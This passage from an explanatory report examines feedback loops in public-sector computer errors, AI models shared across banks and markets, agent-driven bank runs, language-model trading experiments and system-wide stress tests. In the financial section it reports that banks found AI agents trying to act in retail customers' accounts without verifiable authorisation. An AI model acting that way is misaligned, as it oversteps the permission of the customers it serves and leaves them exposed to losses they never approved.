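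A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after evidence from the Royal Commission strengthened the claimants' case, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

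### Comparing the error with the response

The records are detailed enough to trace individual cases. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000. The Post Office sued him and won in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay its legal costs of £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

No reliable total exists for false shortfalls across the Post Office, but they can be roughly compared with the compensation, which averages about £125,000 per claimant. The shortfalls of Castleton, Hamilton and Misra were all well below that, even though their cases were serious enough to reach court. If the average false shortfall was £25,000, the total would be about £330 million and the compensation would be five times as large. That would correspond to a loop gain of 0.8, though compensation also includes interest and is only a crude measure of harm.

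People with shortfall claims can accept a fixed offer of £75,000, while people with quashed convictions can accept £600,000, which suggests how much prosecution added to the compensation. The total cost should also include what the Post Office spent defending its position. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that this was more than £100 million of public money.

In Australia, how much damage the response added depends on what counts as the error. If the A$751 million that the government collected is the direct damage, the two compensation payments add A$587 million, or 78%. If the error is only the wrong figure in the computer, nearly all the damage came from the response, because the figure harmed nobody until an agency demanded the money. According to the Royal Commission, Robodebt cost about A$971 million and saved only about A$406 million.

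### What carries over to AI decisions

A British police force repeated part of this pattern with an AI assistant. In October 2025, the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had supported the ban with a report that cited trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that his force did not use AI. In January 2026 he admitted that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that month.

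The police inspectorate found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. Officers had little reason to question an AI output that supported their view, just as the Post Office had little reason to question a conviction. However, the false claim did not lead to more false claims, and it came to light within about three months because anyone could look up the fixture, whereas subpostmasters had no way to look up Horizon's errors. How quickly an agency's mistake is discovered may depend more on whether outsiders can check the output than on whether the agency used AI.

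Shifting the burden of proof does not require AI either. In 2025 the British tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Many had gone on holiday and come back. The authority had dropped a check against payroll records that would have caught many of the mistakes, and it asked parents to prove that they still lived in Britain. After press reports that autumn, it apologised, brought back the check and said it would contact families before stopping payments. Public criticism led to these changes within weeks, perhaps because the families had passports, payslips and school records to hand.

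Section 69's test for computer evidence was whether the computer was operating properly. That test is poorly suited to AI, because a model can operate exactly as its developers intended and still be wrong about a particular person. Suppose a model checks 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 fraudulent claims and 1,980 honest ones. More than two thirds of the people flagged would have done nothing wrong, even though the model had no bug that a defendant could find.

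AI has one advantage here, which is that an agency that keeps the model and its inputs can rerun it on thousands of old cases and measure how often it is wrong, without waiting for victims to sue. But the agency has to know the right answers. If the Post Office had tested a fraud model against its own convictions, a model that accused innocent subpostmasters would have appeared accurate. If it had trained the model on those convictions, the model would have learned to flag the same kind of shortfall, leading to more convictions. With Horizon, old mistakes influenced new decisions through what managers believed, but a model trained on an agency's past decisions can keep repeating the mistakes in them even after those managers have left.

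## AI models shared by banks and traders

When many banks and trading firms use the same few AI models, they can all make the same mistake at once. Each firm's response then changes the prices and deposits that the others react to. Central banks have described these loops in more detail than AI developers have. But most of what central banks describe has not happened yet, and some experiments suggest that AI could calm markets that people tend to destabilise.

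### What officials have observed

Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). In a Cambridge survey reported by Euronext, 52% of finance firms said they already used AI agents.

Most of these systems have little freedom to act. Breeden (2026) says in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Older kinds of AI play a larger part in trading. The economist Adrian (2026) points out that models already drive a large part of trading in shares, currencies and government bonds, and that some high-frequency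 strategies rely heavily on machine learning.

Barr also reported that major banks had found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts without verifiable authorisation. It is unclear whether the customers had agreed. Agents have therefore begun to reach the accounts from which a bank run would start, although these cases do not amount to a run.

Officials are also already aware that banks depend on a few suppliers. The European Central Bank's (ECB's) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". One of its special features, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (2026), covers the use of AI by banks and asset managers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature found that a common technology can expose firms to the same risks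 even when they use it for different tasks. For example, if a shared model misreads a new kind of company account, one bank may misjudge a loan while another misses a fraud.

Buying models from two leading suppliers would help a bank if one had an outage, but it may give the bank less protection against wrong answers than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

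### What they expect could happen

Barr warned that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways, and that agents could move deposits automatically at the first sign of strain. Breeden warned that agents reacting the same way to the same triggers could make prices more volatile under stress. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks to the global financial system, was more worried about cyberattacks. In an August letter to finance ministers, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called for advanced models to be released safely and for critical suppliers to be resilient (FSB, 2026).

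About 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its November stability report named AI as a salient risk, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Their concerns included cyberattacks and a fall in share prices, so the figure does not show how many expected AI models to sell assets at the same time.

The fall in share prices would not require any AI system to malfunction. Kerbl (2025) reviewed five official reports on AI and financial stability and found that none examined what would happen to finance if AI failed to deliver the returns investors expected. Officials have since begun to examine this risk. Bailey warns in his letter that borrowing by investors, high valuations and optimism about AI could amplify a market correction. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, described how investors might withdraw from funds whose AI shares had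 lost value, which would force the funds to sell. This resembles the liquidity spiral that hit British pension funds, which involved government bonds rather than AI shares.

The most systematic of these assessments is the ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025), a report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board. It considers how properties of AI, such as speed and the uniformity of models, could interact with known sources of systemic risk, such as many firms holding the same assets. A shorter version, SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, acknowledges that AI's wider economic effects remain uncertain.

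Most of these warnings are about how institutions and investors would respond. Estimating how strong the loops would be is much harder.

### Similar models selling together

If many funds take trading advice from similar models, the same bad news can lead them all to sell at once. That alone is a common shock. It becomes a feedback loop if the models treat the lower price as further bad news and recommend selling again.

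Whether that happens depends on how the models respond to a falling price. Let φ be the share of the market that follows the models' advice. For every 1% fall in price, these funds sell k% of their holdings and all other investors buy b% more. As in the pension fund example, let λ be the percentage fall in price when investors as a group sell 1% of the market. The loop gain is then

g = λ[φk − (1 − φ)b].

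The first term in the brackets is selling by funds that use the models, and the second is buying by everyone else. If the models advise buying when prices fall, both k and the gain are negative.

The table shows the total fall in price after bad news causes an initial fall of 1%. It uses invented values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for b.

| Share of market using the models | Total fall if they sell 2% for each 1% fall | Total fall if they buy 1% for each 1% fall |
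|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 0.68% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 0.64% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 0.61% |
| 70% | No limit | 0.60% |

The models are equally similar in both columns. Similarity strengthens their common response, which can amplify or dampen a fall. When only 20% of the market uses models that sell, the other investors buy just enough to cancel the feedback loop. As adoption spreads, more investors sell and fewer are left to buy, which is why the total rises so steeply.

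Variety among the models also greatly reduces the feedback. If 60% of the market uses AI, but half of those funds use a model that sells as prices fall and half use one that buys, the gain drops from 0.8 to 0.08 and the total price fall shrinks from 5% to about 1.1%. Wide adoption is therefore worrying mainly when the models are similar and all sell as prices fall.

There is a little evidence on whether AI-run funds buy or sell when prices fall. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that AI-run exchange-traded funds turned over their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. The AI-run funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. They may have been selling together, but higher turnover alone doesn't show this, because a fund that buys falling shares also trades more.

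### Agents that drain a bank

A bank run is more dangerous because a bank promises to repay depositors in full, on demand, but keeps only part of their money in cash. It repays the first depositors to withdraw in full, and may run out of cash before it can repay the rest.

Many people never act on a small doubt about their bank because moving money is a nuisance. Suppose a company has $1 million above the deposit insurance limit and would lose 20% of it, or $200,000, if its bank failed. If switching banks costs $4,000 in staff time and disruption, leaving makes sense only when the chance of failure exceeds 4,000/200,000, or 2%. If an AI agent can make the switch for $40, that threshold falls a hundredfold, to 0.02%. An agent that is working correctly could then withdraw the money over a rumour that the company would previously have ignored.

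The loop then works as follows:

1. A bank's share price drops, and some agents move their customers' deposits elsewhere.
2. The bank uses up its cash and has to sell bonds, some of them at a loss.
3. The loss makes failure more likely, so it becomes worthwhile for more agents to leave.
4. Their withdrawals force the bank to sell more bonds, and the process repeats.

The speed of withdrawals matters as well as their total size. Suppose a bank has $15 billion in cash and can raise another $5 billion an hour by pledging its assets to lenders. If customers withdraw $40 billion over ten hours, the bank raises $50 billion and ends the day with $25 billion in cash. If agents withdraw the same $40 billion over two hours, the bank runs out of cash after one hour, even though it is just as sound as in the first case.

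Silicon Valley Bank came close to the faster case in March 2023 without any AI agents. The day after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the following morning, when regulators closed it. The actual and expected withdrawals together were around 85% of its deposits, and it could not pledge its assets to the Federal Reserve quickly enough. More than 90% of the deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies whose founders and investors were in touch with one another. AI agents could let a more scattered group of customers withdraw together in the same way.

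Barr suggested that AI agents could shorten a bank run to minutes, according to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). He called for safeguards including checks that a customer has agreed to each specific action and technical limits on what agents can do. The consent checks would stop rogue agents, but they would do little to prevent a run by agents whose customers had told them to keep their money safe.

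A limit on how fast people can withdraw money would slow any run, but people might withdraw earlier to avoid being caught by the limit. This happened with American money market funds in March 2020. The rules let a fund suspend withdrawals once its liquid assets fell below a certain level, and investors withdrew faster from funds that were approaching that level. Regulators removed the rule in 2023.

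Agents could also make runs less likely. An agent that correctly applies the rules on deposit insurance wouldn't withdraw an insured deposit for fear that the bank will fail, whereas frightened people sometimes do. It could spread a large balance across several banks so that insurance covers all of it. A bank that needs deposits could raise its interest rate and attract money from other customers' agents within minutes, although a sudden increase might look like a sign of trouble.

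### When total harm is not a sum

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, developed a general theory of such risks. The authors are economists at the Federal Reserve, writing for themselves. They start from a formula that banks use for loans, in which expected loss is the probability of default × the share of the loan lost × the amount owed. For a single AI agent, this becomes

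expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius.

The *blast radius* is how far the harm reaches. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of making a harmful transfer that would cost 500 customers $2,000 each. The expected harm is 0.01 × $2,000 × 500, or $10,000 a year. If 100 such agents don't interact, an analyst can add up their expected harms to get $1 million a year.

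Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents respond to one another. The total is no longer a sum because each agent's behaviour depends on what the others do, which in turn depends on the first agent. A simple equation illustrates the idea. Let x be the probability that an agent acts harmfully, a the probability when no other agent does, and d the strength with which agents follow their peers. Then

x = a + dx.

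The unknown x appears on both sides. Its solution is a *fixed point*, the value at which each agent's behaviour is consistent with everyone else's:

x = a/(1 − d).

This is the amplification factor again, with d as the loop gain. If a is 0.01 and d is 0.6, x is 0.025 and the expected harm from the 100 agents rises from $1 million to $2.5 million. If stress makes agents follow one another more closely and d reaches 0.9, the harm rises to $10 million. Nagaraj and Lee also find that agents can fail together even without a shared fault when this deference rises under stress.

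Someone who tested each agent alone would measure a but miss d. This is the same error as testing only one pension fund or one power station, but here it comes from a formula much like the one AI risk assessors use.

The theory also shows why adding agents doesn't spread the risk if they share a model. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. An average of one fails per day, whether or not they share a model. With independent models, four or five fail on the worst 1% of days. If they share one model and only that model can fail, all 100 fail on those days. Adding more agents makes the independent group's losses more predictable but leaves the shared group as exposed as before.

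Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk, and that regulators need to limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their argument about monitoring assumes that nobody can stop an irreversible action by reviewing it. That is reasonable for instant payments, but if a bank holds large transfers for an hour, its staff can still stop them. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave estimating real values as an open problem.

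### A model of AI monoculture

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to estimate such values for American markets. In their model, AI-driven investors share some of the same errors, and prices affect the real value of the assets. For example, a company whose share price falls may have to pay more to borrow, which makes it worth less. The next generation of models is then trained on data that include this damage.

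The strength of the loop, which they call the *coupling*, is

r = φρβ/λ′,

and losses in extreme events grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r). The coupling is thus a loop gain. The table sets out what goes into it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ | Share of institutions using AI | 0.70 | Inferred from how similar institutions' holdings have become |
| ρ | How closely the AI systems' signals agree | 0.60 | Inferred from differences in returns among AI users |
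| β | How strongly a gap between price and value changes the value itself | 0.28 | Inferred from how long such gaps last |
| λ′ | How much an order moves the price, after allowing for feedback | About 0.34 to 0.78 | Implied by their range for r |

Multiplying the first three values gives 0.118. If λ′ is 0.5, r is 0.24 and the factor is 1.31, so an extreme loss of 100 becomes 131. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which means AI increases such losses by 18% to 54%.

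The paper's estimates come from the quarterly reports of 10,957 American investment managers from 2013 to 2024. These reports list what managers own but not why they bought it, so the estimates depend on how the holdings are interpreted. Managers' holdings can become more similar because they follow the same index, and a gap between price and value can last for reasons unrelated to feedback. The paper acknowledges that measuring β directly would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions.

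One test in the paper tries to separate shared AI errors from ordinary forced selling. If investors sell because of debt, their returns should spread out under stress, since some have to sell sooner than others. If they share errors, the spread should stay about the same. Among AI users, the spread was 1.08 times as large in stressed periods as in calm ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among other investors, it was 1.41 times as large. The result fits the theory, but the data included few crises, and quarterly figures would miss a crash that was over in a week.

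If β is zero, r is also zero and the factor is 1. In this model, AI systems that make the same errors cause extra volatility but do not amplify losses unless prices feed back into value. A regulator who measured only how similar the models are would therefore miss the part of the loop that runs from prices to value.

Meng and Chen's treatment of λ′ is less convincing. In the pension fund formula, the loop is stronger when each sale moves the price further, but Meng and Chen put price impact in the denominator, so a larger impact weakens the loop. As AI adoption spreads in their model, each order moves the price less and r rises faster than adoption, which they describe as a loss of market depth. But their list of symbols defines λ as the inverse of depth, so a fall in λ should mean a deeper market, which one would expect to dampen the loop.

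For the values in the table, this problem affects the paper's prediction of accelerating risk more than its rough estimate of today's risk. The paper's equation for λ gives the size of the effect if AI systems' shared errors are about as large as the ordinary movements in an asset's value. Under that assumption, doubling adoption from 35% to 70% multiplies r by about 2.12. If price impact belonged in the numerator instead, the same doubling would multiply r by about 1.88. In both cases, most of the change comes from adoption itself rather than from price impact.

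Meng and Chen add two effects that could create a tipping point. Fund managers may adopt AI because they fear losing their jobs if they do something different and fail, so adoption can jump once enough of their rivals have switched. Human analysts then lose practice, which makes the switch harder to reverse. In their model, a market dominated by similar AI systems would also be calmer than usual on ordinary days and more volatile on extreme ones. An assessor who relied on data from calm periods would underestimate the danger, as the Bank of England did with gilt yields.

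### Experiments with language-model traders

Researchers can observe some of these responses directly by placing language-model agents in laboratory markets that economists designed for people. Seung Jung Lee, the co-author of the Federal Reserve theory, had earlier tested herding with Anne Lundgaard Hansen in *Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025). They gave language models a task that the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had given financial professionals in 2009.

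In this task, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at 50 and adjusts after each trade. Suppose the first trader follows a hint and buys. The chance that the asset is worth 100 rises to 70%, so the price moves to 70. The second trader then receives a hint that the asset is worth 0, which cancels the first hint and brings the chance back to 50%. The asset is now worth 50 to the second trader, who should sell at 70. A second trader who buys instead, because the first one did, is herding.

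The professionals made the rational choice only about half the time. The language models made it from about 60% of the time to nearly always, depending on the model, and they mostly relied on their own hints. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles. They also tested a version in which the price adjusts too slowly and following others can be profitable. In that version, the models could be led to herd when they were explicitly instructed to maximise profit.

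*LLM Trading*, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), supports the same conclusion. They placed language models in a market where people reliably produce bubbles and crashes, even though everyone can work out what the asset is worth. The models traded close to that value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's do, but this similarity did no harm in this market because the models valued the asset about correctly.

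A different design gave less comforting results. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, studied markets where traders forecast the price and their forecasts help to determine it. In a well-known version for human participants, the price in a market with positive feedback is

price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast),

plus a small random change. The correct forecast is 60, since 20/21 × 63 = 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price comes out at about 69.5, so the market almost confirms their error. In the version with negative feedback, the price is 20/21 × (123 − average forecast). A forecast of 70 then gives a price of about 50.5, and people soon see that they were wrong. The loop gain is about 0.95 in the first market and −0.95 in the second.

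People usually settle near 60 in the second market but produce long swings in the first. Language models showed the same difference when they could remember three earlier rounds and were set to give more varied answers. The models were not fully rational, and their forecasts were more alike than people's.

These findings are compatible with those of Hansen and Lee. In the herding task, the asset's value is fixed in advance and a trader can profit by ignoring the crowd. But better reasoning about value helps little when the outcome depends mainly on what others do. In the positive-feedback market, for example, a trader who correctly calculates that the price should be 60 will forecast poorly if everyone else says 70.

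An AI model's instructions also affect how it trades. For *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated market and told language models to act as different kinds of trader, including investors who look for undervalued shares and *momentum* traders, who buy what has been rising. The models kept to these strategies even when doing so lost money. The simulated markets sometimes settled at sensible prices and sometimes produced bubbles. Changing one sentence in an agent's instructions could move a fund from one column of the earlier table to the other.

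Bank runs are among the situations where others' behaviour matters most. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which investors decide whether to withdraw from a fund. Each withdrawal forces the fund to sell assets, which hurts those who stay. Simple programs that learned by trial and error withdrew too often, making the fund more fragile than theory predicts. Language models stayed closer to the theory, but their predictions of what other investors would do differed, which made the outcome harder to predict. Funds are less prone to runs than banks because they do not promise to repay a fixed amount.

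### Does AI dampen or amplify?

The experiments are some evidence that language models would dampen bubbles caused by people following the crowd. They are much less reassuring about forced sales and runs, in which selling or withdrawing early can be the sensible choice. These findings should not be combined into a single verdict on AI.

Laboratory traders also have more freedom than real ones. In these experiments, an agent can usually buy when it estimates that a price is too low. A real fund may have to sell regardless of its model's output, because it has reached a limit on losses or because its lenders want cash, as happened to the British pension funds. AI could make such limits more important if it calmed markets and this encouraged funds to borrow more.

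The tested models are also older than the ones banks can buy now, and the newer ones reason better. That should help them value assets, but it could also help a depositor's agent infer that thousands of copies of itself are looking at the same falling share price and are about to make the same decision. If the copies work out that they would all be better off keeping their deposits in the bank, they might do so. But an agent that doubts the others will do the same has good reason to withdraw first.

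More realistic tests are under way. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She also raises the possibility of a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

The earlier table shows why regulators would need the results of such tests before using a switch that removed only the AI traders. If 60% of the market uses AI models that sell as prices fall, switching them off at the start reduces the total fall from 5% to 0.86%. If the models buy instead, switching them off increases the total fall from 0.61% to 0.86%, because the market loses most of its buyers.

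## How bank stress tests came to include feedback

Financial regulators use *stress tests* to estimate how firms would cope with a crisis. For years, they tested banks one at a time without considering what would happen when they all reacted. Critics see much the same gap in AI risk assessments. Regulators have since partly closed this gap in stress tests, first with economic models and then by asking roughly 50 firms what they would do in the same crisis.

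### Testing one bank at a time

A bank's *capital* is what it owns minus what it owes. Its *capital ratio* compares its capital with its loans and other assets, counting risky assets more heavily. In a traditional stress test, the regulator writes a scenario, such as a three-year recession, and each bank estimates its losses, but nothing the banks do changes the recession. Many tests also assume a *constant balance sheet*, in which each bank keeps the same amount and mix of assets throughout.

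Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion and capital of £12 billion, a ratio of 12%. The recession costs it £3 billion, so its ratio in the test falls to 9%. (For simplicity, losses reduce capital but not the asset figure.) If the bank wants a ratio of 10%, it can collect £10 billion as old loans come due without lending it out again. It then has £9 billion of capital against £90 billion of assets.

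Cutting lending works if only one bank does it. If every bank does it, firms that had counted on renewing their loans run short of money, and some default on their other debts. If those defaults cost each bank another £0.9 billion, each has £8.1 billion of capital against £90 billion of loans, which puts its ratio back at 9% and gives it the same reason to cut again. The test happened to get the ratio right, but it missed the loss of a tenth of all lending.

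In *Designing Effective Macroprudential Stress Tests*, Demekas (2015) argued that the results of stress tests for the whole financial system ("macroprudential" tests) should depend on how institutions behave and interact, as well as on the size of the shock and of their reserves. Some central banks had already started to model these effects. In the Bank of Korea's 2012 model, for example, weakened banks lent less, which caused more borrowers to default.

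Yet the official European Union test still assumed constant balance sheets in 2025. Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy* that the banks do the calculations themselves. If each bank could decide how much to shrink, their assumptions would differ, and the combined results might contradict the scenario. Constant balance sheets also make banks easier to compare, so they are still useful for deciding whether a particular bank needs more capital.

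### How much feedback adds to the losses

Krznar and Matheson (2017), in *Towards Macroprudential Stress Testing*, joined a stress test of Brazil's six largest banks to a model of the Brazilian economy. Each quarter, the economy determines the banks' income, which changes their capital. Banks with less capital lend less, which weakens the economy and lowers their income in the next quarter. Without the link from capital to lending, the banks' overall capital ratio fell by 0.5 percentage points over two years. With the link, it fell by 1.4 points, so feedback caused nearly two thirds of the fall.

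The result depended heavily on how banks were assumed to respond to low capital. When Krznar and Matheson also let them raise income or cut costs and dividends, the capital ratio eventually rose to 16%, and feedback mattered less. They used an ordinary economic forecast to illustrate the method and did not present the results as an assessment of Brazilian banks. Including feedback did not make the model's forecasts more accurate. In the version that predicted best, the typical error in the capital ratio a year ahead was 1.5 percentage points with feedback and 1.3 without.

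Couaillier and colleagues at the ECB ran the recession scenario from the 2025 European test through their own model under different assumptions. With balance sheets held constant, the banks' capital ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points. When banks could cut lending, it fell by about 2.7 points if the economy did not react and about 2.9 points if it did.

The traditional test was therefore too pessimistic about the banks. Cutting lending reduced the damage to them, but it also made the economy about 2% smaller after three years than the scenario had assumed. An assessor who counted only bank capital would have concluded that the cuts helped.

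Regulators require banks to build up some reserves in good times for use in a crisis. The ECB economists also tested the effect of releasing these reserves at the start of the recession. The release made the fall in output about 0.26 points smaller, offsetting roughly an eighth of what the cuts in lending had added to it.

A different loop works through share and bond prices. Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test*, modelled 96 banks together with insurers and about 21,000 investment funds. In their model, falling prices lead investors to withdraw money from funds, and the funds sell assets to repay them. The sales lower the prices of similar assets, causing losses for everyone who holds them, and the model repeats the process until the new losses are close to zero. A test of banks alone would miss this, because most of the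 selling comes from funds.

The table compares the three estimates, with losses in percentage points of the banks' capital ratio.

| Model | Feedback loop | Loss without feedback | Added by feedback | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krznar and Matheson | Bank lending and the Brazilian economy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Couaillier and colleagues | Bank lending and the European economy | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
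| Grassi and colleagues | Forced sales and asset prices in Europe | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The three factors do not all measure the same quantity, and the Brazilian one looks large partly because the loss without feedback was so small. But the factors from the first two models differ widely even though both models cover the same kind of loop. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a factor from one country's banks to another's.

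Adding a feedback loop to a model also does little good if the model's inputs are wrong. Grassi and colleagues had to estimate how well banks had protected themselves against falling prices. If that protection covered 10 percentage points less of their market risk, the capital ratio would fall by another 0.4 points, more than the whole effect of the feedback.

### Asking 50 firms about the same crisis

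All three models rely on economists' assumptions about how firms would respond. The Bank of England (2024) instead asked the firms themselves. In June 2023, after the gilt crisis, it launched its *system-wide exploratory scenario* with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms. The Bank wanted to see how their responses would combine, and it did not pass or fail individual firms.

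The scenario covers ten working days. An international political crisis pushes gilt yields up by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 crisis. The extra interest that companies with good credit ratings pay to borrow rises by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund fails.

The exercise had two rounds:

1. The Bank gave every firm the same daily account of events and paths for about 40 prices and other market measures. Firms calculated their losses and said what they would buy, sell, borrow or lend. Bank staff added up the answers, estimated the actions of firms that had not taken part, and looked for plans that contradicted one another.
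2. The Bank and other regulators met the firms, explained what the combined answers showed, and pointed out where firms had misjudged one another. The Bank then made the scenario worse in the markets where the first answers implied trouble, and asked firms whether they would change their plans.

In the first round, falling prices led to about £94 billion of collateral calls on firms other than banks. Most of these firms could meet the calls with gilts or other bonds, so they did not have to sell immediately.

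### What firms had wrongly assumed

The largest misunderstanding was about *repo*, a short-term loan secured on bonds. More than half of the fund managers listed extra repo as a way to raise cash in an emergency. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund that no bank in the exercise would have given an extra loan. The banks had enough money to lend, but they worried that borrowers might fail, especially after the hedge fund did. Many also demanded more collateral when renewing existing loans, as in the margin spiral that Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe.

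Each fund's plan and each bank's caution looked reasonable alone, and the conflict between them appeared only when the Bank compared their answers. It did little harm in this scenario because most funds could use other sources of cash, but a fund that relied on a new loan to meet a collateral call might have had to sell gilts instead.

Firms also misjudged the deposits that clearing houses would demand. Clearing houses guarantee trades between other firms and ask for larger deposits when markets become volatile. The median estimate by firms that deal directly with clearing houses was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. Many firms had assumed that deposits would rise as sharply as in recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so deposits were already high. After several calm years, the same method could make firms expect too small an increase.

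### How the selling moved to corporate bonds

The gilt market held up. Firms other than banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, whereas pension schemes and their LDI funds had sold about £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Regulators had since required LDI funds to hold larger reserves, which let the funds meet their collateral calls without selling gilts.

However, the funds wanted to refill those reserves within days and asked their pension schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets to sell in such a case, and corporate bonds were often high on the list. Insurers and banks were selling corporate bonds too. Banks were willing to hold about £4 billion of them temporarily, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. After the first round, sellers still had no buyers for about £3 billion of bonds. The reserves had protected gilts partly by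 moving some of the selling into corporate bonds, a market less able to absorb it.

Other investors said they might buy corporate bonds once prices had fallen, but most needed weeks or months to do so. They had to check the companies that issued the bonds, and some needed loans that banks were unwilling to make. Few keep spare cash for such purchases, because it earns too little the rest of the time.

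The Bank concluded that the corporate bond market could suffer a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers cannot find buyers without large price cuts. It found no evidence of a spiral like the one in gilts, because most sellers of corporate bonds needed a fixed amount of cash. A scheme that needs £90 million must sell 1 million bonds at £90 each, or 1.125 million at £80. Lower prices therefore cause some extra selling, but much less than in 2022, when each fall in gilt prices led to new collateral calls.

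This finding is uncertain because the exercise may have missed some problems. In the second round, the Bank lowered corporate bond prices and some firms bought more, but about £2 billion of bonds still had no buyer. Prices would have had to fall further than the Bank had specified, which could have caused other problems.

### Intentions, dates and scenarios

The firms reported what they would do, but they may act differently when their own money is at risk. The Bank noted that senior bankers could be more reluctant to buy bonds in a real crisis than they had said. Firms may also want to appear sensible to their regulators. Their answers are still better evidence than an economist's guess about whether a bank would renew a loan, and the Bank could compare them with what firms had done in earlier crises.

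The results also depended heavily on when the Bank measured firms' positions, and the reassuring result for gilts was out of date by the time the Bank published it. The Bank used positions from 31 October 2023, when hedge funds as a group stood to gain from falling gilt prices. By November 2024, they had become large borrowers in the gilt repo market and probably stood to lose. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar crisis, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and use up all that the banks were still willing to buy.

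A different scenario would have put pressure on different firms. Two weeks is long enough for a rush for cash, but too short for many companies to default on their loans. The Bank's second exercise covers a slower crisis in private markets, where investors finance companies without using public stock or bond markets. The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* says the aim is to learn whether the responses of banks and other investors could amplify a downturn and reduce finance for British companies. In June 2026, the Bank sent participants a scenario with a five-year global recession, according to its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026).

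### Proposals for AI stress tests

The Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, called for AI-specific stress tests in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. According to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026), the committee wants the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, to help firms prepare for market shocks set off by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the committee found neither body ran AI-specific tests of markets or cybersecurity.

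The committee published replies from the government, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April. The government agreed that adopting AI safely offers significant opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden has described simulated markets that the Bank is developing with other institutions. These would cover part of what the MPs want, because they examine when AI traders herd.

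Experts at an October 2025 workshop in Canada recommended another kind of stress test, in which AI disrupts the wider economy, for example by causing job losses that leave people unable to repay their loans. *FIFAI II*, published by the country's banking supervisor, OSFI, describes the workshop, which had more than 50 participants. When asked to choose up to two main sources of systemic risk from AI, 44% chose autonomous AI that influences markets, and 30% chose feedback loops and dependence between AI systems.

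Regulators could add job losses to an ordinary stress test by writing a new scenario. The test the MPs want is harder, because AI would change how firms respond. Regulators would need to know which models the firms use, what those models may do without approval, and when staff would override them.

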